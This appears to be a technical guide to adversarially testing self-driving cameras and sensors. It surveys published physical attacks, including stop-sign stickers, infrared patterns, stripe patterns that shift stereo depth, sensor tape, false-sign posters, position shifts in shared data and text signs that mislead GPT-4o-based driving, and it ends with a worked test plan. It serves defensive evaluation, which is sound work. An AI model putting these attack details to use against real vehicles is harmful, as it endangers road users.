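| Position | On the red face, without covering the letters |
| Distance | Must hide the sign from 40 m to 10 m |
| Duration | One minute to attach, two weeks in place |
| Equipment | Colour printer and matt adhesive paper |
| How noticeable | At most one passer-by in 20 thinks the sign needs replacing |

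A photograph of a sign that an attack has hidden from the detector, taken from one distance, covers only one of the frames a car's camera records as it approaches. At 50 km/h, a car travels 30 m in about 2.2 seconds, and a camera at 30 frames per second records about 65 frames in that time.

How noticeable a change is depends on who is looking. *Invisible Reflections* describes an attack that reflects an infrared laser off a traffic sign. Image sensors without an infrared filter register the light, so the recorded image may change a great deal while the sign looks normal to people. With words, a small change to the image can be noticeable because any passer-by may read it. Burbano and colleagues also got their attack to work in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer people in a given street might understand. A tester has to show people the scene to find out whether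 they notice the change, because the number of changed pixels doesn't measure this.

The budgets also trade off against each other. A larger sticker may work from further away but attract more attention. The infrared laser leaves nothing on the sign, but the attacker needs special equipment and has to aim it. It makes sense to fix all six limits before optimising, because otherwise a team can keep relaxing whichever limit prevents the attack from succeeding.

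### Tape, scratches and false distances

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on what the camera observes, such as patches and projections, from attacks on the camera itself, such as stickers on the lens or extra optics. It criticises earlier work for mostly treating attacks on the camera as designed patterns laid over the image, without explicitly modelling physical imperfections such as the scratches used in its own attack.

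In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "Perspective-Shift" attack at the VehicleSec conference. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes it as placing a specific tape over a car's LiDAR sensor or camera. The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors can be reached from outside, and Laskov implies that drivers rarely check them for tape. His account is a reason to include this attack in the vulnerability analysis, but he gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how well the attack works.

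The budget for tape on a sensor differs from the budget for a sticker on a sign. A sticker can affect every car that passes the sign, while tape affects one car wherever it goes, until someone cleans the sensor. The tape can also alter every frame, including those where a mistake does the most harm.

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues misled systems that estimate depth from a single camera by placing ordinary three-dimensional objects in the scene. These systems rely on perspective, and the objects supply false perspective cues without adding anything that looks like adversarial noise.

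### Stripes that move a car by 20 metres

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and works out distance from the shift between their images. Software takes a small area in the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. If the match lies *d* pixels away, the distance is

*Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* the gap between the lenses. With *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 12 cm, a car 12 m away produces a shift of 10 pixels.

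Now put stripes on the back of that car that repeat every 5 pixels. The left image matches the right one at a shift of 10 pixels, but almost as well at 5 or 15. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

*C*(*d*) ≈ *C*(*d* + *n* · *s*),

where *C* is the mismatch at shift *d*, *s* is the spacing of the pattern and *n* is any whole number. A shift of 15 pixels would put the car at 8 m, and a shift of 5 pixels at 24 m. If the software picks the wrong match, the car appears to jump.

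Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns of this kind to control the distance a stereo system reports. They trace the weakness to how cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, both of which can affect the matching. The attack needs no gradients or machine learning. It worked on two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, it could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer.

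The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team also tested the attack in a real driving setting by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was, and half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. The demonstration at speeds of up to 40 km/h took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, so it is weaker evidence than the braking test.

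*DoubleStar* (2021) had already fooled stereo cameras with two strong light sources, which left bright orbs in the two images. According to the paper, the software mistakes the orbs for one object and reports an obstacle where there is none. The stripes instead change the apparent distance of a real obstacle, which may be worse if they make it seem farther away.

*DepthVanish* got a conflicting result when it repeated a pattern inside a patch. The estimated distance was 7.1 m against a true distance of 7 m, so the attack had almost no effect, and *DepthVanish* looked for a better patch structure. Both findings can be right, because the effect depends on the spacing in pixels, which changes with distance. In the example camera, stripes 10 cm apart repeat every 10 pixels at 10 m and every 5 pixels at 20 m. Differences in the pattern, the depth software or the camera could also explain the disagreement.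 A tester should try many spacings and distances before reporting that a camera resists stripes.

This attack also makes the usual distinction between attack tests and weather tests less clear. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that the effect can occur naturally, and the university gives fence stripes as an example of the patterns involved. A manufacturer could justify testing stripes even if it expected no attacks on its cars.

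### How a simulator can flatter an attack

Simulators let researchers test thousands of vehicle approaches to a sign in all kinds of weather, but they introduce their own errors. Researchers often render a scene with a plain coloured rectangle where the patch belongs, then paste the patch over it. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error of a few pixels in locating the rectangle can make the patch look quite different from frame to frame, whereas a real patch would stay the same. The paper argues that this makes attacks look stronger than they are. A pasted patch also lacks the scene's lighting, and it may stop working when researchers render it as part of the scene.

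Their software puts the pattern on the object before rendering and passes gradients back through the renderer. They sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, camera path, weather, attack algorithm and detector. In 14, the detector failed to find the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86, or 46.5%. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54%.

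The path of the camera made a large difference:

| Camera path | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Fixed, from above | 78% |
| Close circle around the object | 65% |
| Wide circle | 45% |
| Fixed, from the front | 41% |
| Flyover | 20% |

A tester who used only the fixed camera from above would report a success rate almost four times that of the flyover. The success rate varied even more by object. Attacks hid traffic lights in eight of eight cases, stop signs in three of ten and fire hydrants in none of ten.

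The choice of attack algorithm made no clear difference here, although it can decide the result of a pixel test. Success rates for a single-step attack, PGD, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack ranged from 41% to 57%. With about 21 cases for each, the sampling error is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, a team planning a physical test probably gains more by adding viewpoints than by adding another algorithm.

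Phute and colleagues then covered a simulated Audi with different patterns and scored how well a detector found it, from 0 to 1. A low score means a strong attack. They left each pattern unchanged across conditions, as it would be on a real car. FCA and RAUCA are camouflage patterns from earlier papers.

| Pattern on the car | Clear noon | Dusk | Night | Flyover | Wide circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
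| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Phute and colleagues' own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

At night, the random pattern hid the car as completely as any of the optimised patterns. FCA had no effect at noon, but a test only at dusk and at night would have suggested a powerful attack. Without the random pattern for comparison, nobody could have told how much the optimisation contributed.

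The moving camera causes nearly as much trouble for the optimised patterns. The researchers' own pattern worked perfectly from the fixed camera in all nine kinds of weather, but did slightly worse than the random pattern in the flyover. They had already removed the perturbation limit for this pattern, so allowing larger changes to each pixel would not have helped.

All of these results come from a simulator. They show how much an attack's measured strength depends on the set-up, but not which set-up is closest to a real road.

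### The same model tested both ways

Testing whether digital scores predict physical ones requires measuring the same models both ways. Burbano and colleagues came fairly close to doing this with their text signs. They photographed a small robot car's surroundings, optimised signs on those photographs, then printed the signs and tested them in front of the robot's camera under different lighting. The robot should have stopped for an obstacle, and the attack succeeded if the model told it to proceed.

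| Model | DriveLM images used in the design | New DriveLM images | Printed sign, robot car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no attack | 6.2% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, attack | 81.8% | 81.9% | 88–93% |
| InternVL, no attack | 29.4% | 33.1% | 17.4% |
| InternVL, attack | 54.7% | 51.3% | 42–54% |

The printed signs worked about as well as the digital ones, and GPT-4o was the easier model to fool in both settings. This is encouraging for digital testing of text attacks. Large letters are also likely to survive printing, because people design them to be legible from many angles. The result is weak evidence about how stickers with fine coloured patterns would perform.

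The comparison has other limits. The robot's surroundings and task differed from those in DriveLM, and the researchers designed new signs for them, so the columns don't compare the same sign before and after printing. The comparison also includes only two models, which would rank in the same order half the time even if digital and physical scores were unrelated. With five models, the chance of a perfect match in order would be only 1 in 120, so a match would be much stronger evidence.

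*Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues) tested an attack that changes the whole background behind a person. In simulation, the attack lowered the share of people a detector found by 43 percentage points, or by 35 points when the detector used a defence called ObjectSeeker. In physical tests with a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames. The attack evidently still works when shown on a screen and filmed. But the simulated result is a drop in the detection rate, while the physical result is the share of frames with no detection, so comparing them doesn't show how much more or less effective the attack was in the physical tests.

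Neither comparison yields a correlation between digital and physical scores, and neither includes a model's robust accuracy at 8/255, so they don't directly support the claim that a camera with a good digital score also resists stickers. A laboratory could test this claim by measuring ten detectors at 8/255 and against the same set of printed stickers, then comparing the two rankings. Until someone does that, testers shouldn't substitute one score for the other.

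### What each kind of test can stand in for

Each test reproduces part of the path from the scene to the model's answer, and it can stand in for attacks that depend only on that part:

| Test | Can stand in for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 8 steps per pixel | An attacker on the camera's data line; comparing versions of one model | Stickers, light and tampering with the sensor |
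| Patch pasted into recorded frames | Choosing between patterns or phrases before printing | Printing errors and real lighting |
| Pattern rendered in a simulated scene | Many distances, angles and kinds of weather | The behaviour of the actual camera |
| Real camera facing a screen | The lens, sensor and image processing | Sunlight, infrared light and true depth |
| Printed sign or projector on a closed road | That attack under the conditions tried | Every other condition |
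| Tape or scratches on a real sensor | The same tampering on the same type of sensor | Other materials and other sensors |

A flat screen is unsuitable for stereo cameras, because everything on it is the same distance away. It also can't reproduce the infrared laser, because it emits only visible light.

Physical tests are the most realistic and give the fewest results. If a camera recognises a stickered sign on all 40 approaches, the true failure rate could still be about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level:

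0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 5%.

A simulator can run thousands of approaches, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the camera. Simulation and road tests can support each other if the tester repeats some of the simulated approaches on the road, including ones where the attack failed. If the road results differ from the simulated ones, there is little reason to trust the rest of the simulated results.

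A digital result logically carries over to physical attacks in one case. If a mathematical proof shows that no pixel values in a given area of the image can hide the sign, then a printed sticker within that area can't hide it either, because the sticker can only produce some set of pixel values there. This holds only for the frames the proof covers, and only if the sticker doesn't affect pixels outside its own outline through glare or a shadow. A failed digital attack doesn't give the same guarantee, because it may have missed pixel values that would hide the sign.

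## Whether a fooled model makes the vehicle unsafe

Stickers on a stop sign can make a detector miss it in half the camera frames while the car still stops at the line. This attack succeeds half the time against the detector but fails against the car. Testers therefore have to decide whether they are testing the model or the whole system before they choose attacks.

### What stands between a wrong output and a crash

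The tracker is usually the first safeguard. It starts following an object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and drops it after several frames without it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares tracker settings from three sources. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo driving software starts following an object after 4 frames and drops it after 6 frames without it, while one from a research paper waits 40 frames before dropping it, or two seconds at 20 frames per second. Neither the tracker nor the sign memory in many cars helps if the detector never finds the sign.

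A map of stop signs helps when someone hides a permanent sign, but not a temporary one at roadworks. Radar can confirm that there is a car ahead but can't read a sign. Automatic emergency braking reacts to obstacles in the car's path, so it won't respond to a missed stop sign until another vehicle is already crossing. If the car has a driver who is watching the road, they can also brake.

When an attack creates a false obstacle, the danger is emergency braking. The pattern that Florida researchers projected onto a vehicle triggered braking within half a second, leaving a driver almost no time to intervene.

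### Ninety per cent per frame

Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the detector in 90% of frames, and the camera records ten frames during the approach. If a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, the attack has to succeed in all ten. With independent frames, the chance of that would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

But neighbouring frames aren't independent. They show almost the same picture, with the same sticker, light and angle, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If an attack with a 90% success rate per frame always worked in either all ten frames or none, it would hide the sign on 90% of approaches. Success also depends on distance, so an attack might always work in nine frames and always fail in the tenth. Its rate per frame would still be 90%, but it would never hide the sign for the whole approach. A rate of 90% per frame can therefore mean anything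 from 0% to 90% per approach.

The car's rules for registering a sign matter just as much. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, the car registers the sign only after the attack fails in four consecutive frames. If the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, the sign would then stay hidden on about 99.9% of approaches, instead of 35% when one detection is enough.

For an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, the arithmetic runs the other way. If a single detection is enough, an attack that works in only 10% of independent frames succeeds on

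1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of approaches. A car that accepts a sign after one frame is hard to blind and easy to deceive, and requiring more frames reverses the problem.

Wang and colleagues, in their study of commercial cars, turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and measure the attack's success per frame, *f*, in each segment:

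hiding success = *f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) · (1 − *f*₂) · … · (1 − *f*ₘ)

With five segments and 50% success in each, a hiding attack works on 3% of approaches and an appearing attack on 97%. The formulas give only an estimate because they still treat the segments as independent, but they account for where on the approach an attack fails.

Applying them to published attacks changed the attacks' ranking. An attack method called SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. In white-box tests, the hiding version worked in 87.1% of frames, about three times as often as the appearing version. Over whole approaches, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. RP₂, an older sticker attack, worked in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of approaches. A tester who chose attacks by success per frame would have preferred SIB's hiding version, although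 the appearing version is about twice as likely to affect what the car does.

### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system and reported that its printed signs fooled a car consistently in real driving conditions. The result showed that such attacks were possible, but not how many cars were vulnerable.

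Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and presented the results at the security conference NDSS in 2025. Two of the models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks and built each one on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations across the five pairs. They drove towards each printed sign three times, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the empty roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

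| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked on all three runs and the other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6%. The attack with the highest reported transfer failed on every car, so the original figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign under every attack.

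To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues showed each one a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. The researchers suggest this may be a major reason the attacks did so badly.

Their own results fit that explanation only partly. The car without a lasting memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, so memory can't explain its resistance. The car that two attacks fooled had a lasting memory, which didn't stop them. It seems at least as likely that the patterns didn't transfer from the public detectors to most of the commercial ones.

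The tests also don't rule out more successful attacks. An attack that works on 60% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the slow test gave each camera far more chances to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted all the cars sold by five brands and tested one model from each of four. Because they recorded a symbol on the dashboard, the tests can't show whether any car would have failed to brake.

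### Attacks aimed at the braking distance

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues traced the effect of detection errors through to the car's braking. They printed adversarially altered stop signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 m to 4 m away, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance band, most of which were 5 m long. They then fed these rates into a driving simulator, where tracking, planning and control software drove a car at 25 to 35 mph. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what happened next.

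The best of the existing attacks hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet none of them made the car run the stop sign. They failed at the distance that mattered. A car at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and 6 m/s², this is

13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 m.

In one case, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 m, so the tracker was following it early enough for the car to stop.

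The researchers then redesigned the attacks, optimising each pattern only for the stretch between the point where the detector can first see the sign and the point where the car must start braking. Earlier attacks had given every size of sign equal weight in the optimisation, but the researchers weighted each size by how often it would appear as the car approached. A sign's width in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a steady speed the number of frames in which it has a given width is proportional to 1/*s*².

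The redesigned version of FTE hid the stop sign from YOLOv5 in 62.3% of frames, up from 41.0%. At 35 mph, the car ran the sign in all ten runs instead of none. Across all conditions, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The earlier 0% violation rate was therefore a poor measure of the car's safety, because the attacks had been designed without accounting for its braking distance.

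How hard the car braked also affected the results. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 m to stop at 6 m/s² and about 36 m at a gentler 3.4 m/s². The original FTE attack caused no violations with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

The 0% result did not extend to pedestrians. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt, not designed around braking distance, led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. The redesigned pattern raised this to 82%.

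The simulation may favour the car because it dropped detections at random at the measured rate, which again assumes that frames are independent. Real misses tend to come in runs, and a tracker drops a sign only after a run of misses, so the 0% could somewhat understate the danger of the older attacks.

### Recorded video and simulated driving

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product, uses to estimate the distance to the car in front. When that car was within 20 m, a patch computed with Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 m, while random noise caused an error of 0.30 m. If a car 15 m ahead seems to be almost 50 m away, cruise control might speed up.

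The study can't show whether a fooled model would make the vehicle unsafe, because the researchers used recorded video. In such an open-loop test, the next frame is the same whether the car brakes or accelerates, and emergency braking can't intervene. The 34 m result therefore applies only to the model, even though the model comes from a working product.

The same study shows why defences need a test at vehicle level. Retraining the model on a mixture of attacks reduced the 34.45 m error to 5.84 m. But on images with random noise, the retrained model underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 m away by about 43 m on average. A carmaker that looked only at the short-range figure might remove one hazard and introduce false braking.

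*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator on Transfuser and Interfuser, two systems that use neural networks to turn camera and LiDAR data into driving commands. The tests attacked only the cameras, in three ways: blur like that which sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint ghost objects made by changing each pixel by at most 4 or 8 steps. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

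Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, with 11 collisions and three red lights. Its LiDAR worked normally throughout, so having a second sensor didn't prevent the crashes. Blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still led to two collisions. Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the commands it can give, and under the same occasional blur it ran one red light and hit nothing. But the controller also made Interfuser so cautious that, even with no attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

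The other results are erratic. With ghost objects at 4 steps per pixel, Transfuser scored 23.4 when the objects appeared in every frame, 1.1 in every fourth frame and 60 in every eleventh. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than with no attack. Sahu and colleagues think the effect depends on whether a disturbance covers something important at the time. Chance could also explain much of the variation, because all the results come from one 1.1 km route, and a slight change in the car's behaviour alters the traffic around it. The study is good evidence that brief disturbances can cause crashes, but not a reliable basis for ranking the attacks.

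### Small errors that pass the checks

Some systems let cars share sensor data, so that one car can detect what is hidden from another. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) consider an attacker who controls one of the sharing cars. Their attack, PosePert, shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by up to 0.5 m in each of three frames, without adding or removing anything.

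A rough calculation shows how an error lasting only three frames can matter. At ten frames per second, a vehicle that seems to move 0.5 m sideways over three frames appears to be drifting at about 1.7 m/s. If the car's software assumes that this drift will continue for two seconds, it expects the vehicle to end up another 3.3 m to the side, which is about the width of a lane. The tracker, which normally helps the car cope with missed frames, carries the false movement forward in this case.

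One existing safeguard compares the shared data with what each car detects for itself, and raises an alarm if they differ over an area of more than about 2.7 m². An invented car would exceed that limit, but a real car whose reported position is shifted by 0.5 m still covers most of its true position, so the difference stays small. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the safeguard caught 47% to 73% of attacks with single shifts of 0.5 to 2 m in simulated data, but only 5% to 13% of attacks with repeated small shifts.

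With white-box access, PosePert reached "danger" rates of 25% to 46% on three perception models in replayed simulated traffic where nobody reacted. A case counted as dangerous if the software predicted that the shifted vehicle would come within 3 m of the victim, so these rates don't measure crashes. On recordings from real roads, the rate was 11.1% (5 of 45 cases). When the victim used a prediction program the attacker had not prepared for, the rates in simulated traffic were 38% to 50%, so keeping that program secret would not have helped much.

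Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA. PosePert caused false braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and cut the car's speed by an average of about half within a second. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, the attack delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst of these, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. The samples are small, but the car did react to the false position. The researchers' own defence, which examines the data around each nearby vehicle separately, flagged the attack in all 22 runs.

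The evidence supports two readings. One is that the safeguards work and benchmark scores greatly exaggerate the danger: 28 of 30 combinations had no effect on the commercial cars, and the stop-sign attacks caused no violations even though they hid the sign in most frames. The other reading is that those attacks mostly failed because researchers designed them without considering the rest of the car. Attacks that accounted for the braking distance or the alarm threshold often succeeded.

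I find the second reading more convincing for test design, because defences for image classifiers also held only until someone designed an attack for them. A tester should treat the tracker, the sign memory and the alarms as defences and adapt the attack to them. The results from commercial cars still matter for estimating today's risk, since an outsider may not know a car's tracker settings or the point at which it starts to brake.

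### Defining success for the vehicle

At system level, an attack succeeds if the vehicle does something it shouldn't. The tester has to define each failure in advance, for example:

| Failure | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Missed stop | The car crosses the stop line without stopping |
| Late braking | Less than 1.5 seconds remain before impact when the car starts to brake |
| False braking | The car brakes hard with nothing in its path |
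| Lane departure | A wheel crosses the lane marking when the route doesn't require it |
| Wrong display | The dashboard shows a false sign, or no sign, when the driver needs the information |

These failures need separate counts, because a combined score can hide what happened. Under strong electromagnetic interference in every frame, Transfuser scored 0.26 because it got stuck after about 3 m, without a recorded infraction. Under constant blur, it scored 0.13 and had 11 collisions. The scores are nearly the same, but only the car with constant blur would have been a serious danger to other people.

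The tester should also repeat every run without the attack, because a car may miss some stops anyway. The report should state the speed, the braking strength and the tracker settings, since any of them can change the conclusion. If the car has a driver, the report should state how much time the driver had left to intervene, rather than assume they would have.

### When to test the model on its own

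A supplier may sell the same camera to five carmakers whose vehicles have different brakes, trackers and ways of remembering signs. The supplier can't count missed stops for a car that hasn't been built, but it can report how often each attack succeeds in each 5 m of the approach, and the longest run of frames in which the detector misses the sign or reports a false one. A carmaker can put these figures into its own simulator, much as the 2023 study did, but could do little with a single average over all distances.

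Model tests can also narrow down which patterns to try on the test track. The team should pick those that work just before the car has to brake, even if others work better on average.

A car can also pass a test because of conditions that later change. It may stop at a stickered sign only because its map lists the junction, and then run a similar sign at a new junction that isn't on the map. A software update might make the braking gentler, which in the 2023 simulation turned a harmless attack into a dangerous one. Switching off one safeguard at a time, in a simulator or on a closed track, shows how much the result depends on each.

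Finally, a tester can't credit the safeguards with stopping an attack that never fooled the model. In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign tests, random noise lowered a standard detection score to about 70%, while Auto-PGD left it at 95%. They suggest that Auto-PGD had little effect because their detector had only one class to recognise. But Auto-PGD is a guided search, so if it did worse than random noise, it probably wasn't working properly, unless the noise was much larger than the changes the attack was allowed to make. If a car stopped correctly in a test with that attack, the tester would learn almost nothing about its tracker or its brakes.

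## A worked test plan for a traffic-sign camera

A car that stops at an altered stop sign has passed a meaningful test only if the attack was serious. A laboratory should therefore set the attacks, their budgets and the number of runs before the driving tests begin. The plan below is for an invented camera, and its figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

The camera sits behind the windscreen of a car with a human driver. The car brakes for the stop signs the camera reads and adjusts its cruising speed to the speed limits. The camera has no infrared filter, because the manufacturer wanted good vision at night. It has three defences: a memory that keeps each sign until the car has passed it, training that makes the model less sensitive to stickers, and a program that checks signs for infrared patterns.

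### Harm, effort level and routes

The tester first defines what the car must not do:

- cross a stop line without stopping
- slow by more than 20 km/h for a sign that isn't there
- exceed the real limit by more than 10 km/h because it misread a sign

The manufacturer claims resistance up to 19 points, the top of the Moderate band. The printed patch and the query attack fall within that level, based on the earlier scores for attackers with published code. The laser attack is two points above it, so the tester names it in the report but tests only the other four routes.

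The two attacks are a printed patch on a stop sign and a poster that the camera mistakes for a sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertising. They drove two production cars past the posters ten times per scenario, and the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign 97% of the time. Only 21% of the 121 people they surveyed took the posters for real signs. Older patches meant to hide signs mostly failed on commercial cars, so a plan that tested only patches on stop signs would probably miss this camera's more likely failure.

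**A purchased camera.** The team runs a query attack such as PatchBandit on a spare unit and prints the resulting pattern.

**Light.** In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues printed a pattern on transparent film and put it in front of an infrared lamp two metres from the sign. Like the infrared laser, the pattern is visible only to the camera. In 90% of frames from drives at 30 km/h, a classifier misread a speed limit as the higher one the researchers had chosen. The attack might take a week (1), a proficient person (3), the published code (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 9 points.

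An attacker can interfere with the sensor by sticking a patterned film on the windscreen in front of the camera. A recent attack of this kind, tested by He and colleagues, uses scratched lenses, but it targets distance estimates, so the team has to adapt it to hide signs.

The team leaves out the data line because the camera authenticates its video. It also leaves out the model file and the update channel, because it estimates that an expert would need more than six months to get past the encryption. Such an attack scores 19 points for time and 6 for expertise, 25 in total.

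### Adapting the attacks to the defences

Because the camera remembers signs, the team optimises the patch for the part of the approach where the patch works worst, rather than for its average performance. For a misread speed limit, Wang and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The attack has to work close to the sign if it does, and far away if it doesn't. The team can find out which applies by showing the spare camera a 30 sign and then a 50 sign in the same place.

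The anti-sticker training resembles a defence in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The researchers placed two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, and the defended versions did so in 12. The camera was never more than 4.6 m from the sign, and the researchers had computed the bars using other, fixed models. They left attacks that use direct access to the defended model for future work. The test team therefore trains its own substitute model with the same defence and optimises the patch against it.

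For the infrared check, Zimmer and colleagues report that a detector they designed achieved an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of up to 99%. The test team shouldn't assume the camera's check performs as well until they have searched for films that change the reading without setting off the alarm. The query attack needs less adaptation, because the purchased camera already contains all three defences.

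The white-box reference is a patch of the same size as the printed one, computed with the camera's own model file and defence code. It therefore differs from the in-scope attack mainly in what the attacker knows.

### The budget for each attack

| Attack | Model knowledge | Queries per pattern | Hours | Cost | Area | Distance | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Public models | 0 | 160 | $100 | 900 cm² | 50–16 m | 300 |
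| False-sign poster | Public models | 0 | 160 | $250 | 3,600 cm² | 30–0 m | 300 |
| Query attack | Purchased camera | 10,000 | 320 | $1,500 | 900 cm² | 50–16 m | 300 |
| Infrared film | Public models | 2,500 | 320 | $50 | Whole sign | 30–0 m | 300 |
| Windscreen film | Public models | 0 | 320 | $20 | 25 cm² | 50–16 m | 300 |
| White-box patch | Model file and defence code | No limit | 80 | Staff time | 900 cm² | 50–16 m | 300 recorded, 30 driven |

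The patch and the query attack both scored 0 for knowledge of the target, so the team may use only what anyone can download, buy or measure. The white-box patch is deliberately exempt from this limit.

*Queries.* The 10,000 queries fit into one night and are about ten times PatchBandit's median query count against one common detector. Zimmer and colleagues capped their search at 2,500 queries, which took about four minutes. They queried their own classifier and found that the patterns often transferred to others.

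Each route gets two months of one person's work, or 320 hours, with the two scene attacks sharing one allotment. An expert who spends two months with specialised equipment scores 7 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 18. A third month would raise the total to 21, above the claimed level. An expert without specialised equipment could work a third month and stay within it, so the report should state whether the patch was still improving when the time ran out. The reference gets two weeks, enough to run the attack several times and check that it worked properly.

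The costs are estimates of what an attacker would have to spend, except for the $50, which is the upper limit Zimmer and colleagues give for their equipment. The poster costs more than the patch because it takes a large print and rented computing time (Ma and colleagues used a single data-centre graphics processor). The $1,500 covers a spare camera and the electronics to read its output.

*Area.* The two bars in the 2026 defence paper covered about 19% of the sign, which is roughly 900 cm² on a stop sign 75 cm across. The earlier example of a physical budget allowed only 400 cm², so it would have excluded these bars, which researchers have already used in an attack. The poster is 60 × 60 cm, the size Ma and colleagues printed. The windscreen film covers the patch of glass the camera looks through.

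*Distance.* Wang and colleagues started their drives about 50 m from the sign, beyond the range at which the cars detected a clean one. At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 6 m/s², this car needs 16 m to stop, so it can't stop in time for a sign it first reads from closer than that. The poster and the infrared film are tested from 30 m because their inventors used that distance.

### How many approaches

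If an attack succeeds on a share *p* of approaches, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The short form works well for about 30 or more approaches, but the table uses the exact form. The times in the table are based on three minutes per approach, because Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours per car to test 14 signs with three runs each.

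| Approaches, no success | 95% upper limit | Track time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |

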